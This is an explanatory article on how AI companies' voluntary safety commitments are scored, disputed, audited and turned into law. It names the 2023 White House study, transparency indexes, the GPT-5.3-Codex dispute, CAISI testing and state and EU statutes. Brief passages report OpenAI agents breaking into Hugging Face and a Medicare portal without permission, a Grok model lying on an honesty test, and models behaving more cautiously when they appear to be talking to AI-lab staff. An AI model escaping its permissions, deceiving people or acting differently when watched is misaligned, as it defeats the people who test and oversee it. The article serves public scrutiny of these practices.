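The first deadlines under the 2026 accord are still to come, so nobody can judge yet how well its six signatories will keep it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments and found an average of 53%. This is the share of checks for which the researchers found enough public evidence, which may be quite different from the share of promises the companies kept.

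### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

The commitments rarely specify how much a company must do to meet them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 smaller promises, taken word for word from the text, and asked a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator, about each. The commitment on reporting flaws became two indicators, and the one on public reporting became seven, such as whether a company describes its model's limitations.

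They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. They collected the main documents by hand, then used an AI search service to look for more and read the results. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. For Microsoft, this was its own Phi-4, not the OpenAI models it hosts.

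Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time on whether a company had shown that it kept a promise. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For instance, the companies promised to "protect children" without saying from what.

### Scores by company and by commitment

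| Joined | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The running text of the paper gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but only the figures above fit its own group averages.)

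OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple four, though Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 did much better than those that signed in September, probably for reasons other than the date. Inflection signed in July and scored no better than the weakest September companies. The other six July companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places. Membership itself earned each of them two points for sharing information, a small part of their average lead of about ten indicators over the other companies. They are also among the richest companies in the industry and have the most staff to do this work and write about it.

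| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Making it easier for outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The 92% average for marking AI-made content overstates how well the companies did, because the researchers automatically gave full marks to the half that did not make models that produce sound or pictures. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

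Palantir also got full marks automatically for protecting model weights, because it does not develop frontier models. Half of its 14 points therefore came from promises that did not apply to it. The paper's abstract puts the weight security score at 17% because it counts Palantir as zero, while the results section puts it at 23% because it gives Palantir full marks.

### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

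In 2023 the companies promised to keep unreleased model weights in a secure environment, to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. Each promise became one indicator. The evidence had to concern the models, so general statements about computer security did not count.

| Company | Secure environment | Limited access | Insider programme | Score |
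|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | Yes | No | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI earned its second point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic was the only developer to show that it had an insider programme. It lost the point for limited access because its policy described access controls without tying them specifically to weights. Google got that point for limiting access to "necessary personnel". The researchers did not mention weights when explaining Google's score either, so they may have been more lenient with Google than with Anthropic.

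Meta had said that it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had started. IBM and Nvidia sell security services of this kind to customers but scored zero, because neither had clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models. Both probably do, but when a company makes a promise to the public, the public should be able to find some evidence that it is being kept. One sentence from each company might have been enough.

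### What the scores can't show

The zeros for IBM and Nvidia illustrate the study's main weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The study counts a lack of public evidence as failure, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything. A company with excellent safeguards that it hasn't described publicly therefore gets the same score as a company with none.

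Later evidence suggests that at least some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights probably had measures they hadn't published. At the end of 2024, by the researchers' count, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect weights. A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 8 of 13 developers disclosed their measures. The two groups overlap only in part, and some companies may have improved their security in the meantime. But Wan and colleagues attribute the better result partly to their own project, which had prompted companies to disclose more.

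The study also cannot show that the companies' promises caused the conduct that earned them points. Meta earned one point for supporting climate change research and another for a free deep learning course, but the documents cited for both date from 2022, the year before Meta made its commitments. Measuring the effect of the promises would require comparing the sixteen companies with similar ones that never signed, or each company's conduct before and after it signed, and the study does neither.

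A "yes" can also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting such material in private messages. The researchers were stricter about companies' assessments of themselves. Meta, for example, had counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers wanted to see sharing beyond what was already public.

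### Two broader indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. Of the 100 yes-or-no indicators in its 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others with help from an AI agent. All 13 could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average as a result.

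The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the test may explain much of this fall, since 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. Half as many companies sent in their own reports as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

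The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. Its summer edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Institute staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades. They could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and not every expert graded every area.

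Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparing for AI that people might be unable to control. Reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect this. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, which concerns the company's opinions more than its promises. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

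| Company | 2023 commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group, down 14 points | C or C+ (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group, down 5 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | Middle group, down 6 | C (2.01), for Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | 73% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 39, down 2 | Not graded |
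| Meta | 67% | Middle group, down 29 | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | Did not respond | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Middle group | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group, down 37 | F (0.33) |

(The Safety Index gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and as a C+ in its text.)

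In all three assessments, companies said more about what their models can do than about the harm the models might cause. All 16 companies in the 2023 study described their models' abilities, but only five had published safety tests for severe risks. In the Transparency Index, 12 of 13 developers disclosed tests of ability and four disclosed tests of risk when they released the model. The Safety Index reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. The agreement between the first two findings is weaker evidence than it appears, because two researchers worked on both projects and the methods are similar.

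A company can score very differently depending on what is assessed. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, partly because it disclosed everything the researchers asked about training data and computing power. The White House commitments did not cover any of that, and IBM scored zero on three of them. OpenAI, by contrast, came first on the commitments but near the bottom of the large developers on transparency, where it earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. Both of OpenAI's results may well be right, because it tests its models extensively but discloses very little about how it makes them.

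All three assessments also depend on what was public at the time. The Safety Index reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the reviewers that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and they warned that this left the risks of internal use largely unassessed. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its agents had already reached the internet without permission in May.

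### Cloud providers and specialist developers

A company's resources seem to affect its score on the 2023 commitments more than whether it also provides cloud computing. The cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon averaged 72%. Among specialist developers, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82%, but Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 43% or less.

On the specific commitment to test models by simulated attack, OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks, while Google got 67% and Amazon and Microsoft got 33% each. Microsoft had described building capacity for outside testing but did not make clear that outsiders had tested its models. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

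The cloud providers did better on the promise to help address society's greatest challenges, where Google and Microsoft scored 67%, Amazon 33% and Anthropic zero. Amazon had cited its work with companies that use AI to develop drugs, but it lost a point because the researchers decided that selling services to those companies was ordinary business.

The Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. Amazon tends to disclose the same things as Google, and OpenAI the same things as Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied 60% of the indicators on risk and 80% of those on safeguards built into the model. Amazon satisfied 40% and 60%, and Google 20% and 40%.

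None of these assessments measures how well cloud providers act as hosts of other companies' models. Amazon was scored on its own Titan and Nova models and Microsoft on Phi-4, and the Safety Index leaves out both companies. Nobody has scored how well Amazon looks for misuse of Claude on Bedrock, or how well Microsoft guards its copies of OpenAI's weights, although far more customers probably depend on that work than on Phi-4. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role, which would give researchers hosting commitments to score.

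### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework fell due at the Paris summit in February 2025.

| Signatories | What they delivered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Had already published frameworks before the deadline |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Published in February 2025, the month of the summit |
| xAI | A draft in February 2025, a fuller version in August |
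| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | Published by December 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu | Nothing by June 2026 |
| IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax, 01.AI | Not among the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 |

Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI signed late and had only days to prepare. The three largest cloud providers delivered what they had promised. The eight companies that had not done so by December 2025 include all three Chinese signatories and IBM, which is otherwise a strong supporter of disclosure.

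The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies and possible breaches of them. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes xAI's February draft policy as mostly placeholders and the August version as six months late. In the August version, xAI did promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time.

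xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts as an agent, as coding models often do. This looks more like a plain breach than most accusations against AI companies, because the threshold was a number and anyone could compare it with the result. Vaguer frameworks do not expose their owners to this sort of embarrassment, so the episode may also have taught other companies to avoid numbers.

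### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In the model's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability for cyberattacks, "activating the associated safeguards". It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of precautions, which included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

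Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the accusation concerned a second set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyberattack capability and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. A breach could have legal consequences because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

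OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report. Its tests indicated, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for this ability and was relying on substitutes.

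The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped tests of how long AI can work alone, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

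OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its reading on the day of the release, when it could have said nothing. But it applied caution unevenly. It couldn't tell whether the model had reached the cyberattack threshold, so it assumed that it had. It couldn't reliably measure the model's independence either, but there it assumed the best, which let it release the model without further safeguards. Even if OpenAI always intended this reading, the public learned of it only when the company needed it for the release.

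Nobody with authority has publicly settled the matter. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

A similar argument followed the Hugging Face breach in July. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, more than a month before OpenAI classified any model that way. One of the experts who graded OpenAI for the Safety Index founded Encode, so the groups that watch these companies also overlap.

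### Google's late and missing safety reports

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. Critics thought this broke Google's promises to report publicly on its models, and 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It also said that it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model before release.

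The critics have the stronger argument about the purpose of safety reporting. A safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and calling a release experimental does not make it safer to use. Google has a fair defence based on the wording, because neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reporting on a new model. If either had required a report on the day of public access, whatever the release was called, there would have been little to dispute.

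A second dispute began in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", as this one plainly did. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

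A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers, plausibly but without proof, that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had access to a frontier model for a week while Google was pointing to the evaluation of the old one. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test but failed to show that it had. Outsiders had only a spokesperson's word, and Google's two answers are difficult to reconcile, since it probably wouldn't have needed further evaluations if the old ones applied.

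### A promise that Microsoft kept

In July 2023 Microsoft and the other companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, or to add AI to their existing reward schemes. Microsoft launched a new scheme for AI and described it that autumn in an update for the Bletchley summit. It later created another for Copilot, its AI assistant. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for this commitment.

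Anyone can confirm that the schemes exist, because a reward scheme only works if the company publishes the rules and invites reports. A researcher who finds a flaw can also report it and see whether Microsoft answers. Microsoft did what it promised, though the evidence doesn't show how many serious flaws the schemes have uncovered or whether Microsoft would have started them without the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only other companies to get full marks for this promise. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero, although keeping it takes little more than a public web page, staff to read the reports and money for the rewards.

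## Audits, government testing and laws that can check a promise

Microsoft's reward schemes are easy to check because they work only if the public knows about them, but most safety promises concern what a company does in private. An outsider can verify such a promise if it names a specific action and a date, the company discloses evidence, and someone independent has enough access to confirm that evidence. Breaking the promise should also have a consequence, because otherwise a company loses little when someone catches it and has less reason to allow checks.

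AI companies often promise that outside experts will test their models before release. The 2023 White House commitments included a version of this promise. The table shows how each of the five conditions applies to it, with invented details in the last column.

| Condition | How a company could keep the bare promise | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact act | Two consultants try a chatbot for an afternoon | Three named organisations each spend at least 200 hours testing every new frontier model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
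| Date | Customers use a "preview" while the tests continue | The tests end at least 14 days before any customer can use the model |
| Disclosed evidence | The company writes that "external experts" tested the model | The testers publish their methods and results, and list what they could not see |
| Independent checker with access | A firm that helped design the safeguards confirms that they work | An auditor with no other business with the company reads the contracts and test records and interviews staff |
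| Consequence | The company releases the model whatever the testers find | The company fixes serious problems before release or pays a large fine |

Even the stricter version would have missed OpenAI's break-ins of summer 2026, which happened before release.

Actual practice is closer to the middle column. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing up to December 2025. Most testers had only the same access as ordinary users, and companies' reports sometimes did not name the testers. Companies often updated a model without inviting them back. Contracts were usually confidential, and developers could influence what testers examined, when, and what they published.

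Failing a check also often has no consequence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted shared ways of measuring, channels for reporting failed checks to others, and a duty to fix what testers find.

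### How an independent audit works

A tester tries to make a model do something dangerous, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside auditor rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as an early example at the most basic level.

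The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, will require every large frontier developer to have an audit each year from 1 January 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But a developer can still pick a firm it expects to be lenient, and the Act does not specify whether a past consulting contract counts as a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

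The auditor then needs a standard to apply. Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to settle the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company with loose rules can pass more easily than one with strict rules. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind.

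The developer must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of documents it published with redactions. To protect secrets, it may require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no copies. The Act does not expressly mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. For instance, an auditor might learn from OpenAI's records that on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue before the Hugging Face breach, but would probably have to ask them why.

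Finally, the auditor writes and signs a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and to send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details from both the public copy and the officials' copy if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

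Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for how far readers can trust an audit. A first-level auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A second-level auditor sees more private material and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. A fourth-level auditor could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

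An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, when a company updates a model or its safeguards, and an annual audit alone could miss several generations of a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions stop being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major release or serious incident.

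### Who can do the work, and what threatens their independence

The six companies in the 2026 White House accord have until 31 December to hire an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule favouring accredited firms, but the accord does omit these details.

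Some candidates, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, study how frontier models behave and what they can do. Others, such as Schellman, know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. This is also a reason to doubt that any one firm could do the whole job by the end of December. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. People with those skills can earn far more by building models.

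Some groups are trying to fill the gap. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that sets standards for insuring AI. The service combines a conventional security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026, promotes frontier audits. Its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to become the auditor itself. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from AIUC and from employees of leading AI companies. The employees' donations suggest that some insiders want more outside scrutiny, while AIUC has a commercial reason to want more audits.

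The main threat to auditors' independence is earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, a problem already seen in accounting. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and the German payments firm Wirecard as warnings. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them will always depend on a few clients. A charitable auditor avoids this problem but still needs the developer's permission to get access.

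Amodei proposed in September that evaluators should work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that such evaluators would find it hard to criticise the company because its staff would become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but an evaluator working inside the company could notice a dismissed alert much sooner than an annual auditor would. Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk, and a separate auditor could review their work.

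Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving this right in a first proposal already gives up on safety. That goes too far, because publishing a working attack would help criminals. A better safeguard would be to let the evaluators say publicly whether the removed material would change a reader's conclusion.

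Another difficulty is that even an honest auditor with full access could see better behaviour from a model than a criminal would. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they seem to be talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user.

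### What the government tests and what the public sees

A government tester does not depend on fees from the company it tests. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Amazon and Meta were not among the five.

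CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. Testing such a version is a good way to learn what someone who stole the model's weights could do with it, but it is less useful for judging how well the safeguards protect the public once the model is on sale.

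The agreements therefore give an independent checker unusually deep access, but the public learns very little. NIST announced the number of evaluations but not their results. Days after President Trump signed an order on AI testing in June, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The agreements are also voluntary, and NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary too. If CAISI found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, customers might never know.

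Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objects to relying on a single laboratory check. The research institute cites CAISI's view that monitoring a system after release is crucial. It also wants audits and studies of the system's wider effects. This criticism is strongest for harms that depend on how people use a product, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, because a test for skill at designing weapons would not reveal them.

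### The secret review under Executive Order 14409

The June order, Executive Order 14409, asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency, NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency were to build a classified test for deciding which models the review covers.

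The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. A coalition of groups from left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out.

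The review is voluntary on paper. The order disclaims any licence or clearance requirement, and De Mooy notes that a president can't create one unless Congress has already granted the power to do so. But in the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved users for two weeks. Companies that have seen what the government can do to a competitor have good reason to cooperate, and Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

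The process may therefore have consequences, but outsiders cannot predict them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive in May that it was unclear whether the government would try to block a model or insist on changes if testing found a risk. De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations had early access to models, with no published criteria for choosing those organisations.

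The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. De Mooy points to American export rules for encryption, which long stated the strength at which a product needed review while the government's methods stayed classified. The same approach would let the White House publish the types of ability that trigger a review, the time limit and the outcome. At present a company can truthfully announce that its model went through government review, but customers can't find out whether the reviewers had serious concerns.

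### How the law gives promises force

In the United States, a company can face legal action for a false promise even if no law required it to make one. Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC could act against a developer that falsely told customers outside experts had tested a model, or against a cloud provider that promised not to share customers' prompts with a developer and then did.

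Unlike researchers, the FTC can also demand internal documents and testimony. By October 2026 it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and Axios reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas do not mean that either company misled anyone.

The FTC would find it much easier to disprove an exact claim, such as "three laboratories tested this model", than a vague one, such as "we develop AI responsibly". A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less or use vaguer wording. A company's first deception case usually ends in an order to stop rather than a fine, but the company faces heavy penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.

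State and European laws go further by requiring companies to do some of what they had promised.

| Law | Voluntary promise it turns into a duty | Does it reach a cloud provider that only hosts a model? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | Any specific public claim, once made, must not mislead | Yes, for the provider's own claims | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
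| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from 2028 | The same, plus an independent audit | Generally no | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
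| EU AI Act, with fines for these models since August 2026 | Testing models, reducing severe risks, securing models and reporting serious incidents | Generally no | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The three state laws

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework has become law in three American states, though the duty in Illinois begins only in 2028. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

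California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, calls this "a self-described policy commitment", not an audit requirement. A company could comply by describing a very small role for outsiders. But if its framework promises that three laboratories will test each model, California can penalise it for using only two. As with the FTC, a company that promises more takes on more legal risk.

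Illinois closes part of this gap by requiring an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York do not require one, and compares how the three states protect employees who report dangers. New York's law has no such protection, while Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it. Such protection could matter as much as the audit, because employees already have the access that auditors must negotiate for. An engineer who knows that a published safety claim is false can tell the attorney general without waiting for an auditor to ask about it.

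Illinois also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is small for these companies, and a public lawsuit would probably hurt them more by damaging their reputation.

The Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but defines the term narrowly. Most incidents qualify only if someone dies or is injured, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On the published facts, OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal meets none of these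 tests, so a similar law might not have made OpenAI tell Australia any sooner.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose "systemic risks". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them and reduce those risks. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, up to $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in turnover. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and have it taken off the European market.

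A code of practice explains one way to comply with the Act. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The code comes closest to turning "outside experts test our models before release" into a rule. Fortune (2026) reports that it requires developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. There are exceptions, including one for companies that look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. That exception could become important while qualified evaluators are so scarce. Brundage and colleagues also found that the code fully covers the risks of misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the California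 and New York laws cover them only in part. The code partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the state laws leave out.

### What the laws leave out for hosted models

The Illinois law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model or starts its training. Amazon could become one through its own Nova models, but not by renting out Claude. However, one clause sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current registration. That might apply to a cloud provider hosting a model whose developer had failed to register, though the developer is responsible for registering. The EU's duties similarly fall on the company that puts a model on the market as its own, and a host normally has them only if it changes the model substantially.

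This also leaves a gap in the audit. Anthropic's auditor in Illinois could ask how Anthropic protects its unreleased weights, because the Act requires its safety framework to cover them. The copies of Claude on Bedrock are already released and run in accounts that Anthropic can't enter. The auditor could read Anthropic's contract with Amazon, but the Act gives the auditor no right to inspect Amazon's machines or the records of how AWS looks for misuse.

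## Whether voluntary promises serve the public or the companies

Where the law doesn't cover something, as with Amazon's copies of Claude, the public has to rely on companies' promises. Some critics think these promises are part of the reason the law doesn't cover more. They call this ethics washing, after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment.

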